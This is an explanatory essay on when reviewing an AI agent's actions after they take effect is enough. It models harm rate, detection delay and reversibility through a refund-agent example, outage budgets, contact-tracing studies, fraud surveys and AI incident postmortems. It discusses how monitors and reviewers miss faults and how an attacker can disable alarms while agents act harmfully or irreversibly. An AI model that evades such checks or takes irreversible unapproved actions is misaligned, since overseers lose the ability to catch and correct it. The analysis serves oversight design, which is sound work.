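# When After-the-Fact Review Is Enough: Harm Rate, Detection Delay and Reversibility

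## What after-the-fact review is and what it must achieve

After-the-fact review is a way of supervising an automated system in which people, or software working on their behalf, judge its actions after they take effect. The reviewers then stop any fault they find and repair what they can. The alternative is prior approval, where a person or a check must accept an action before it takes effect.

Auditors make much the same distinction between detective and preventive controls. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) gives priority to prevention. This is a reasonable default, since stopping a wrong payment is usually easier than recovering it. But a preventive check takes time on every action, right or wrong, and a fast system may take thousands of actions a day. Organisations therefore need to know when they can let actions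 through and correct mistakes later.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GOEX*, applied the distinction to AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act as well as write. They called the two approaches "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation. In their running example, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to the boss, and the assistant instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Under prior approval, the user would see the wrong name before the message went out and decline to send it, losing only a few seconds. Under after-the-fact review, the assistant sends the message at once and the user notices the mistake later. By then the wrong recipient may have read it, and email services let a sender take a message back only for a short time.

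Patil and colleagues nevertheless prefer the later check in most of the settings they consider, because people often find a result easier to judge than a plan. Few users can tell what a block of code will do by reading it, but many can look at the outcome and tell whether they wanted it. They compare this to baking, where you learn more by tasting the cake than by checking the recipe. They concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. One could add that the advantage almost disappears when the proposal and the result look the same, as they do with an email. They also prefer the later check only if the user can undo the action or, failing that, has some assurance that the possible damage is bounded.

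Whether a check is prior approval or after-the-fact review depends on whether the effect has already happened when the reviewer gets a say, not on what the check is called. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a common pattern of "post-execution review" in which a person inspects the results of an agent's actions before the agent commits them or continues. If nothing reaches the outside world until that person agrees, the check is prior approval of the commit, even though the agent has already done its work. The opposite mislabelling is more dangerous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent's request for permission after an irreversible step as "notification rather than control".

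### Why fast automation pushes the check later

Prior approval limits a system to the speed of its reviewer. This is tolerable when an agent takes a dozen steps and a person is sitting in front of it. Many products started by assuming these conditions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems with an approval step and found that most of them request approval for single commands or calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the drawback in the company's own programming agent. Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away.

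*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls it impossible for humans to approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions. It lists monitoring and batch review of actions among the other forms of oversight. An organisation that still requires approval for each action has to manage the queue of requests. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it can add delay, pause the less important agents or hire more reviewers, but each option has drawbacks.

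Meanwhile, a growing share of agents' work changes something, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment, rather than only reading or analysing data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that tools that make such changes rose from 27% to 65% of total use over those 16 months. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often an agent called a tool afterwards, so the figures are better evidence of the rise than of the share at any one time. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but potentially high-stakes use is growing fast in some areas, including financial transactions.

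Speed puts pressure on approval by people, but an organisation with a fast agent can still use prior approval if software does the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans send each action through an automated classifier before it runs and block those the classifier flags as dangerous. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar classifier. Automated approval removes the queue, but the classifier will miss some bad actions, and only a later check can find those.

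### A refund agent, and five terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose a retailer lets an AI agent pay refunds to its customers. The agent pays 2,000 refunds a day, averaging £40 each, or £80,000 in total. On a normal day, 0.1% of the refunds are wrong, which is two payments. Then a fault makes a further 1% wrong, adding twenty bad payments a day.

If a clerk needed one minute to check each refund before payment, the checks would take more than 33 hours of work a day and, on a normal day, catch two mistakes worth about £80. The retailer would understandably rather review refunds after paying them. Whether that is enough depends on what happens once the fault occurs.

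A fault episode runs from the first harmful action a fault causes until the fault stops causing harm. Suppose a software update on Monday morning introduces the fault in the retailer's agent, and the fault causes its first wrong refund at lunchtime. On Wednesday afternoon a clerk realises that the agent is making more mistakes than its usual couple, and that evening an engineer switches it off. The episode lasts from Monday lunchtime to Wednesday evening. It excludes the hours between the update and the first wrong refund because no one lost anything in them.

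The harm rate is the harm that the fault adds per unit of time during the episode. It depends on how many actions the system takes, what share of them the fault makes harmful and how much harm each of those does. For the refund agent it is £800 a day, if wrong refunds are of average size and the retailer counts the whole payment as harm. The figure excludes the two ordinary mistakes a day, which would have happened anyway, though they make the fault harder to notice.

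Detection delay is the time from the first harmful action until a person or an alarm identifies the fault. If a customer reports a mistaken refund on Monday afternoon and the help desk corrects it as one of the day's usual errors, the retailer still doesn't know it has a fault, so the detection delay continues until Wednesday afternoon. Response delay is the time from identifying the fault until the harmful actions stop, here from Wednesday afternoon to Wednesday evening. The two delays together make up the correction delay. The longer the correction delay and the higher the harm rate, the more damage the retailer has to deal with.

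### Noticing, stopping and repairing

After-the-fact review is worth relying on only if it detects the fault, stops it, and repairs enough of the damage. Success at one does not make up for failure at another. For example, a retailer that finds a fault within an hour but cannot switch the agent off will continue to make losses.

Reviewers can easily miss errors. On a faulty day 22 of the retailer's 2,000 refunds are wrong, so a manager who checks ten at random has roughly a 90% chance of finding no errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that later checks in general can miss failures that leave no visible sign. A software test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part, a second AI model may overlook a subtly wrong edit, and a person cannot audit every action of a fast agent. The last point matters because the argument from speed applies to later review too. If an agent acts too fast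 for people to approve each action, it also acts too fast for the same people to inspect each one afterwards. They can keep up only by inspecting fewer actions, selected through samples, alarms and complaints, and accepting that they will miss some errors.

*Look Before You Leap* instead proposes a check that refuses any action it cannot verify in advance, accepting that some good actions will be refused. This looks sensible for the commands and file edits that the proposal covers, since software can often establish whether an edit does what the agent intended. It is less clear how well the check would work for refunds, because there may be no way to verify at the moment of payment whether a customer received a broken kettle.

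Somebody needs the authority to stop a fault and the means to do it, such as a way to pause the agent or withdraw its access to the payment system. The organisation must also decide what the agent does while a decision is pending. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent keeps acting while a reviewer considers a case, the reviewer may reject an action after other effects have built on it. The agent in the refund case pays more than eighty refunds an hour, around the clock, and would continue to do so while people decided whether to switch it off.

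Organisations may be most tempted to take repair for granted. Bengio and colleagues cite a risk-management framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI which holds that the ability to stop an agent is insufficient without some way to reverse its impact. Even an undo command may not reverse it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one's own computer does not withdraw a version already released to the public, and that cancelling an agent's request does not delete data that somebody has already copied. It recommends describing undo by its consequences. The retailer has not repaired a mistaken refund until the £40 comes back, even if its own records mark the refund as "reversed". Repair begins with a look-back, a search for every earlier action that the fault affected, because the retailer has to know which refunds to recover.

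After-the-fact review can be enough even if it leaves some damage unrepaired. A retailer might accept losing a few hundred pounds in a rare fault so that it can pay honest customers quickly, but a hospital whose system sends out wrong doses has no comparable sum it could write off. The organisation has to judge how much unrepaired damage is acceptable, preferably before a fault occurs.

### How people supervise agents in practice

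Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some evidence on how users divide their effort between approving and correcting. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the company's public interface, which customers use to run their own agents, they could see only individual tool calls (single requests by the model to use a tool).

At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

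Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step, but instead monitoring the work and stepping in when something needs redirecting. That seems plausible, and it would mean that users chose to move from prior approval towards later correction. But interruptions are a poor measure of how often users notice faults. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day, so the "experienced" users are very heavy users, who may have differed from the rest at the outset.

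It is also unclear how far habits from programming carry over to other work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release, whereas the refund agent's payments go out with no stage for such checks.

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found some form of human involvement in 73% of the calls. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows.

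The 0.8% figure is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct mistakes later, but it needs careful interpretation. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they validated the results against internal data where they could. Their checks showed that Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper bound. All the data come from one provider's models. The sample also gives most weight to agents that make many small calls, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

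A more basic limit is that Claude judged each call in isolation. A file edit is reversible on its own, but it may go into a public release an hour later. Even a small share of irreversible actions also adds up over a long task. If these actions were spread randomly across calls, an agent making 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one. They surely aren't spread randomly, since some agents never take an irreversible action and others take little else. The retailer therefore can't use an average across all agents to work out how many of its own wrong refunds it could recover.

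## Writing down the damage and the test it must pass

To decide whether it can afford to correct mistakes later, the retailer needs to estimate what a fault would cost before somebody stops it. The simplest estimate multiplies the harm rate by the correction delay:

D = rT

Here D is the gross damage (the damage before any repair), r is the harm rate and T is the correction delay. For the refund agent r is £800 a day, so the fault that ran from Monday lunchtime to Wednesday evening, about two and a quarter days, cost about £1,800. Over five days it would have cost £4,000.

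The formula makes remedies easy to compare. Stopping faults twice as fast saves as much as halving the share of refunds they spoil, so a retailer that buys its agent from another company and cannot make it more accurate can still reduce its losses by stopping faults sooner.

Some of the money may come back. Let v be the recoverable share, the part of the damage that the retailer can restore once it has found the affected refunds, and let c be the cost of recovering each pound. The retailer loses D(1 − v) outright and spends Dvc on recovering the rest, so its loss after repair is:

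L = D(1 − v + vc)

Suppose the retailer can recover 60% of the money at a cost of 20p per pound recovered. A five-day fault then costs it £4,000 × (1 − 0.6 + 0.12), or £2,080. Even if it recovered every pound, it would still spend £800 on recovery.

If c reaches 1, repair saves nothing. This can happen quite easily, because c includes the cost of the look-back. The agent pays 10,000 refunds in five days, and a clerk who spent a minute on each would need about 167 hours to find the bad ones. At £15 an hour, the search would cost £2,500, which is more than the £2,400 the retailer stands to recover. The retailer would have to narrow the search first, for instance to the type of refund the faulty update affected.

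The recoverable share can also depend on the delay. Suppose the payment provider lets the retailer recall a refund for up to three days. If a steady fault ends after five days, the retailer can recall the refunds from the last three, which might explain a figure of 60%. If the fault ends after ten days, the retailer can still recall only the last three days' refunds, or 30%. The gross damage doubles to £8,000, but the loss after repair almost triples, from £2,080 to £6,080.

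### Three separate tests

The retailer still has to decide whether it can accept these losses, which takes three tests.

The most familiar test is whether the expected yearly loss is acceptable. If the retailer expects four faults a year, each lasting five days, its expected loss after repair is £8,320. It might well accept this if it has set a limit of £10,000 a year.

The retailer must also be able to afford the worst credible episode, meaning the worst combination of harm rate and delay that it cannot reasonably rule out. A fault that made a quarter of all refunds wrong over a four-day holiday weekend would cost £20,000 a day, or £80,000 in total. A retailer with £50,000 in the bank could not pay for that, even if its average yearly loss stayed within the £10,000 limit. If it expects such a fault once in fifty years and recovers nothing, the fault adds £1,600 to the yearly average, bringing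 it to £9,920.

Finally, correction must come before the undo deadline, the moment after which nobody can reverse a given harm. For refunds, missing the deadline mostly costs money, which the loss formula already includes through v. The deadline needs its own test when money cannot make up for the harm, for example if the agent sends a customer's address to a violent former partner. A short average delay is not enough in such cases, because one slow correction can allow irreversible harm.

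*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, argues against trying to avoid the deadline test by putting a price on every harm. An agent might leak credentials, misdirect money and break a compliance rule in the same session. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and say that choosing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". The warning seems right, though organisations do make such trade-offs, and an explicit price at least lets other people object to it. It is safer to set a limit for each kind of harm and use prices only where the organisation would accept compensation.

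### Google's outage budget

An organisation can also work backwards from the harm it will accept in a year to how long each fault may last. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (2017) does this for a Google service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time.

The target allows outages for 0.01% of the year's 525,600 minutes, or about 53 minutes. The service relies on five others, each available 99.999% of the time, whose failures may use up 26 of those minutes. This leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults. The engineers expect four such faults a year, one that affects the whole service and three that each affect a fifth of it. If all four last equally long, together they do as much harm as 1.6 complete outages of that length. Dividing 27 by 1.6 gives about 17 minutes to detect and recover from each fault.

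The article allots two of the 17 minutes for the monitoring system to raise the alarm and five for the on-call engineer to start investigating, which leaves ten for limiting the damage. The detection delay is thus two minutes and the response delay is 15. The article recommends automating the switch to a backup, because a service that relies on a person to trigger the switch has probably already exceeded its budget.

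If 17 minutes is too short, the engineers can reduce the number of outages or the share of the service that each one affects. If they confined the one complete outage to a fifth of the service, the four outages would do as much harm as 0.8 complete ones, and the engineers would have about 34 minutes for each. Preventing one of the three small outages instead would give them only about 19 minutes for each.

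The retailer can do the same with its £10,000. If it expects four faults a year at £800 a day and assumes it will recover nothing, it can let each fault run for just over three days. A five-day delay passed the yearly test only because the retailer expected to get 60% of its money back. If it doubts that, it could aim for three days or try to prevent two of the four faults, which would let each remaining fault run for just over six days.

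Outages suit this arithmetic unusually well because an outage can never affect more than the whole service, and the calculation counts every minute equally. The article makes exceptions for antilock brakes and pacemakers, where almost perfect reliability is not good enough. A yearly budget would be little use for a pacemaker, because the patient could die within the first few minutes of an outage.

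### When the harm grows

The formula D = rT assumes that a fault does as much harm on its last day as on its first. That assumption fails if the harm spreads. For example, a few customers might discover that the agent refunds items nobody has returned, and post the trick on a discount forum. More people would claim each day until the retailer stopped it.

Suppose the harm rate starts at r and grows continuously at rate g. After t days it is re^(gt), and adding up the harm from the start until time T gives:

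D = (r/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

If the harm rate doubles every two days, g is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. A ten-day fault that starts at £800 a day costs about £71,600, compared with £8,000 at a constant rate. More than half of that cost falls in the last two days, so cutting the delay from ten days to eight saves more than £36,000.

The constant-rate formula is a good approximation when T is much shorter than 1/g, which is about 2.9 days in this example. If the retailer stops the fault within 14 hours, allowing for growth adds only about 11% to the estimate. An organisation that corrects faults very quickly may therefore not need a precise growth rate.

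Delays also vary from one fault to the next. At a constant harm rate this doesn't affect the average damage, because a long episode costs more by as much as a short one costs less. With growing harm, the long episodes cost far more than the short ones save. A common simple assumption is that the delay follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of stopping the fault in the next hour stays the same however long it has already run. With a mean delay of m, the mean damage is then:

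mean D = rm / (1 − gm)

This holds only if m is less than 1/g. Longer episodes are rarer but cost more, and once m reaches 1/g, the cost rises at least as fast as the episodes become rarer, so the mean cost is infinite. The table shows the damage for a fault that starts at £800 a day.

| Delay, or mean delay | Constant harm rate | Doubling every two days, fixed delay | Doubling every two days, exponential delay (mean damage) |
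|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £800 | £960 | £1,220 |
| 2 days | £1,600 | £2,310 | £5,210 |
| 2.5 days | £2,000 | £3,180 | £15,000 |
| 5 days | £4,000 | £10,700 | No finite mean |
| 10 days | £8,000 | £71,600 | No finite mean |

No retailer can lose an infinite amount, so suppose wrong refunds cannot exceed £80,000 a day, the agent's usual total, and the mean delay is four days. The mean damage is then about £33,000, but half of all episodes cost less than £3,800. Roughly 60% of the mean comes from the 3.6% of episodes that last more than 13 days. A retailer that estimated damage from its last ten faults would have about a 70% chance of missing these long episodes entirely, and could easily conclude that faults do little damage.

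The exponential assumption is probably too pessimistic for a fault that becomes easier to notice as it grows. A clerk who overlooks twenty bad refunds a day may well notice six hundred. Very long delays would then be rarer than in this calculation, but only if somebody looks at the refunds.

### How delay decides whether an outbreak ends

Epidemiologists face a harder version of this problem because each infection causes others. Isolating an infected person sooner prevents some of those infections, so the delay before isolation affects how fast the harm grows as well as how long it lasts.

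*Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2020) models the effect of two delays. The testing delay runs from first symptoms to a positive test, when the person isolates. The tracing delay runs from the positive test until health workers or a phone app reach the person's contacts. The paper measures success by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

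With physical distancing alone, the reproduction number in the model was 1.2. Testing and contact tracing lowered it to 0.8 when there were no delays, 80% of people with symptoms took a test and 80% of contacts were reachable. But with a testing delay of three days or more, even perfect tracing could not bring it below 1. Isolating people on the day their symptoms began prevented about 50% of the infections they would otherwise have caused, while isolating them three days later prevented only 14%.

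Testing delays allowed more infections than tracing delays of the same length. With no delays, isolation and tracing together prevented 79.9% of onward infections from each diagnosed person. A three-day tracing delay reduced this to 62.4%, but a three-day testing delay reduced it to 41.8%. Tracing cannot start until the test result arrives, so a slow test leaves both the person and the contacts free to infect others. In the refund example, however, a day's delay in noticing the fault does exactly as much damage as a day's delay in switching the agent off.

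Three days is not a general limit for contact tracing. Kretzschmar and colleagues found that tracing reduced the reproduction number by a similar percentage whatever its starting value. Their best realistic case, a 30% reduction, is enough to stop an outbreak when the number starts at 1.2. If the number starts at 2.5, their figure for a population without distancing, the same reduction would leave it at about 1.75, and the outbreak would keep growing even with no delays. They also assumed that isolated people infect nobody, which makes tracing look more effective than it would be in practice.

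An accident in England offers a partial check against real data. In September 2020, 15,861 positive test results failed to upload to the national contact tracing system, which delayed tracing by about three days. Fetzer and Graeber (2020) estimated that the failure led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues instead followed the affected people and their reported contacts in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (2023). They compared them with 43,742 cases from the same days that had uploaded normally.

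They expected most of the harm to fall on people who had met the contacts before the contacts were traced. Among those outside the contact's household, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. But most were in the contact's household, and the overall rates were almost identical (5.8% and 5.7%). Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly, although deaths were too rare for the study to detect a small effect.

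These results do not refute the model. The patients received their own test results on time, so the failure lengthened the tracing delay but not the more damaging testing delay. Tracing in the comparison group was also slow, typically finishing three days after the test. Findlater and colleagues also could not count infections among unreported contacts. Still, the gap between the two estimates is a good reason not to calculate the harm of a delay from a growth formula alone. Extra delay may do little harm if the process was already slow, or if the people at risk live together and isolation barely protects them.

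The wider evidence is similarly uneven. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, found that in modelling studies prompt and thorough tracing could stop the spread, while delayed tracing could only slow it. Observational studies also linked tracing with better control, but the review rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. Another review, *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that tracing may still be effective after delays of up to three days.

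### When a bad fault is also a slow one

Multiplying an average harm rate by an average delay gives the average damage only if the two are unrelated. Suppose half of the retailer's faults cost £400 a day and half cost £1,200, and that half last two days and half last eight. The averages are still £800 and five days, and multiplying them gives £4,000 per fault. But the true average is £5,200 if the expensive faults are also the long ones, and £2,800 if they are the short ones.

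The second pattern is more likely for ordinary accidents, because people notice large faults sooner. The first can occur when a fault overwhelms the people correcting it. *The impact of contact tracing and testing on controlling COVID-19 outbreak without lockdown* (Yuan and Blakemore, 2022) describes how a rapid rise in cases can overload tracing and testing, which delays diagnosis and lets the virus spread further. Similarly, many refund complaints at once could keep the retailer's clerks too busy to look for the cause.

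Fraud can produce the first pattern too, since a thief has reason to hide. Nagaraj and Lee build this into a formula for the expected harm from an AI agent, which they adapt from the one banks use for loan losses:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts or the amount of money. For the probability, they assume that each step an agent takes has the same chance h of being harmful. They write the number of steps as T, but N avoids confusion with the correction delay. The probability of at least one harmful action in N steps is then:

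1 − (1 − h)^N

Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly say that when h is small, doubling the number of steps before a review raises this probability "super-linearly", or more than proportionally. Each extra step adds less than the one before, because it matters only if every earlier step was harmless. If the probability is P for N steps, it is 2P − P² for 2N steps, which is less than double. At a hazard of 0.4% per step, which they use in one of their simulations, the chance of at least one harmful action is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. At a hazard of 18%, which they use for an agent under attack, the chance rises only from 91% to 99%.

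Longer runs without review could still be disproportionately dangerous, but only if the hazard rises or the blast radius grows during the run. For instance, early errors might make later ones more likely, or the agent might gain access to more accounts as it works. The formula holds the hazard constant, so it doesn't capture the first of these effects.

The formula also counts an episode with ten harmful actions the same as an episode with one. This is reasonable if the first harmful action does all the serious damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database. For a fault that keeps producing wrong refunds, the expected number of harmful actions is more useful. That number is Nh, the number of steps times the harm rate, so it rises in proportion to the number of steps.

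Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is what Nagaraj and Lee call recoverability:

ψ = probability of detecting the harm in time × probability of remedying it once detected

This serves much the same purpose as v. An organisation that catches 80% of harms in time and can remedy three-quarters of those has a ψ of 60%. Splitting the figure this way shows whether detection or remedy needs work, since better refund recalls cannot help with a fault that nobody finds in time. But the formula leaves out the cost of repair.

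If the retailer estimates each of these factors separately and multiplies the averages, it could badly underestimate its expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee simulated an agent that is attacked in 3% of customer sessions. An attack raises the chance of a harmful action at each step, lowers recoverability from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775, 2.1 times as much. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

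These parameters are all illustrative, so the factor of 2.1 is not evidence about real agents. The direction of the error is more general, because an attacker who disables an alarm before stealing money raises the harm rate and the detection delay together. An organisation can allow for this by calculating the loss separately for ordinary faults and for attacks, then weighting each loss by how often it expects that kind of event.

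Nagaraj and Lee also prove a result about irreversible harms. They require the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below a limit, which is one way to make the worst-episode test precise. In their example the limit is $2,500, and an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that 1% is at least $29,700. The agent fails the test however much the organisation spends on detection and repair. To pass, the organisation would have to prevent the action that causes the loss, for instance by removing the agent's permission to perform it.

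The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. This is true by definition of after-the-fact review, but it need not be true of prior approval. In one of the paper's simulations, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions examined. The result is a good reason not to rely on later correction for large irreversible harms, but it does not show that checking actions in advance would be useless.

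## Measuring the time from first harm to stopped harm

Once the retailer knows which refunds were wrong, it can calculate the harm rate from its payment records. The correction delay is harder to measure, because for much of that time nobody knew anything was wrong. The delay can also include several waits that need different remedies. Clerks who take two days to notice a fault need better information, but engineers who wait two days for permission to switch the agent off need more authority.

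The delay runs through six events. For the fault that lasted from Monday lunchtime to Wednesday evening, the record might look like this:

| Event | Time | Wait | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm: the agent pays the first wrong refund | Mon 13:00 | – | Payment log |
| First visible signal: a customer reports a mistaken refund | Mon 15:00 | 2 hours | Help-desk record |
| Someone notices: a clerk realises that mistakes have become more common | Wed 15:00 | 48 hours | Incident ticket |
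| Cause identified: an engineer traces the mistakes to the update | Wed 17:00 | 2 hours | Engineer's notes |
| Decision: a manager agrees to switch the agent off | Wed 18:00 | 1 hour | Approval message |
| Harm stops: the agent pays the last wrong refund | Wed 19:00 | 1 hour | Payment log |

The detection delay is 50 hours and the response delay is four hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the 54-hour total passed between the customer's report and the clerk's realisation. A faster off switch could save at most an hour, or about £33, whereas noticing the fault a day sooner would save £800.

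The manager could instead pause the agent as soon as the clerk raised the alarm, and the engineer could look for the cause afterwards. This would save two hours, but every false alarm would make honest customers wait for their money.

### Timing each step

Logs give a time for each event, but some of the times need careful interpretation. The retailer can date the first harm only by looking back, and a more thorough search may find an earlier wrong refund. The retailer also identifies the first visible signal in hindsight, when one complaint among dozens looks much more significant than it did on the day. People often suspect a problem for some time before they open a ticket, so it helps to ask when they first suspected it. The episode ends with the last wrong refund, which may come after an engineer presses the stop button, because queued payments can still go out.

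A retailer with only a few faults a year can add to its records by running drills. To time the response, it could tell the on-call engineer on a Saturday night to treat the agent as faulty, and measure the time until the agent stops paying refunds. To time detection, it could plant wrong refunds to an account it owns and measure the time until somebody raises the alarm. If staff know that a drill is coming, both times will be too short.

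Drills probably measure response time better than detection time. Switching off the agent takes about the same work whatever the fault, but the retailer can plant only the kinds of mistake it has already thought of.

### Why the slowest faults matter

Suppose two retailers each have ten faults and take an average of two days to stop each one. The first stops every fault in two days. The second stops nine in half a day each but takes 15.5 days to stop the tenth. If each fault costs £800 a day until it is stopped, both retailers lose £16,000.

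With the same three-day limit on recalls, the first retailer can recall every wrong refund. For its slowest fault, the second can recall only the refunds from the last three days, so it has lost £10,000 for good. Its median delay of half a day doesn't reflect that loss and makes it look four times as fast as the first retailer.

The longest delay and the share of faults that last past the undo deadline are therefore worth recording along with the mean. But they are the hardest figures to estimate, since a retailer with four faults a year needs two and a half years to collect ten.

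### How long fraud goes unnoticed

Detection can take a long time when somebody is hiding the harm. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys investigators every two years about fraud that people commit against their employers. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 2,402 investigators each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

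| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Losses rise broadly in line with duration, as D = rT predicts. But the survey compares different frauds rather than following each one over time, so it cannot show what one more month would have cost. It therefore does not support ACFE's claim that each month without detection resulted in $9,400 more in losses.

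Part of the pattern comes from who commits the fraud. Among owners and executives, the median loss divided by the median duration was $20,700 a month, and the median fraud lasted 23 months. For ordinary employees, the figures were $6,300 and eight months. Owners and executives stole faster and also went undetected longer, so multiplying an average harm rate by an average delay is misleading.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Just over half the tips came from employees and 21% from customers. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one.

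Frauds caught by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by tips and 24 months for those that the police brought to the organisation's attention. ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. This may overstate the advantage of active methods. If monitoring catches the simple frauds early, other methods are left with the difficult ones and would look slow even if they worked well.

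The closest match to the refund agent is a cashier who rings up false refunds or cancels genuine sales. In the 62 such cases, the median duration was again 12 months, but the typical loss was only about $1,200 a month. The retailer's agent loses about £24,000 a month. A shop can survive a year of the cashier's losses, but not the £292,000 it would lose if the agent's fault lasted a year before repair.

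An accidental fault should usually be found sooner than a fraud, since nobody is hiding it, whereas 89% of the frauds in the survey involved concealment. The survey also asked each investigator for their largest case, which favours frauds that had longer to grow, so 12 months may be too high even for fraud.

### When complaints arrive but nobody recognises the fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists the dates of the faults that made its model Claude give worse answers in August and September 2025. One fault lasted a month, even though nobody was hiding it.

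On 5 August, a fault at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when the reports became more frequent and persistent in late August.

The fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If traffic was steady, that hour did as much harm as 20 hours at the original rate. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. If Anthropic had found the fault within three weeks, it would have avoided the most harmful days.

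Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, and the three produced different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow detection. Its tests missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change, which had seemed routine.

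One of the later faults sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change responsible after eight days. Such an obvious symptom may have helped shorten the delay, though the company was already investigating by then.

The postmortem also shows how much a measured delay depends on the end point. A notice that Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quoted at the time gives 4 September as the end of the month-long fault, which makes the delay 30 days. But Anthropic did not finish installing the fix on its own platform until 16 September, which could make the delay up to 42 days. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the whole incident as resolved on 17 September. An organisation comparing two faults needs to use the same end point for both, preferably the last harmful action.

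A fault can also continue in one place after it has been stopped in another. Anthropic reversed the third faulty change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing complaints about that model too. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems. Another series of faults followed in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three overlapping changes to the company's programming agent. According to LeadDev, they began on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, and Anthropic reversed the last after four days. It had resolved all three by 20 April, 47 days after the first began.

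This does not prove that the new tests failed. The March and April faults were in the product built around the model, and the first was a deliberate choice to reduce Claude's reasoning effort so that users would wait less. Anthropic later decided this was a mistake, but a test designed to find broken software could easily miss a bad decision of this kind.

### Checks that take seconds

Detection can be much faster when software checks the result of each action. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests such a system for AI agents. Each rule names a tool and describes a harmful result in ordinary language, such as a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. After using that tool, the agent checks whether the harm has occurred. If so, the agent abandons its task and tries to contain and repair the damage.

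| Type of agent | Time to detect | Time to contain and repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Household tasks in a simulation | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
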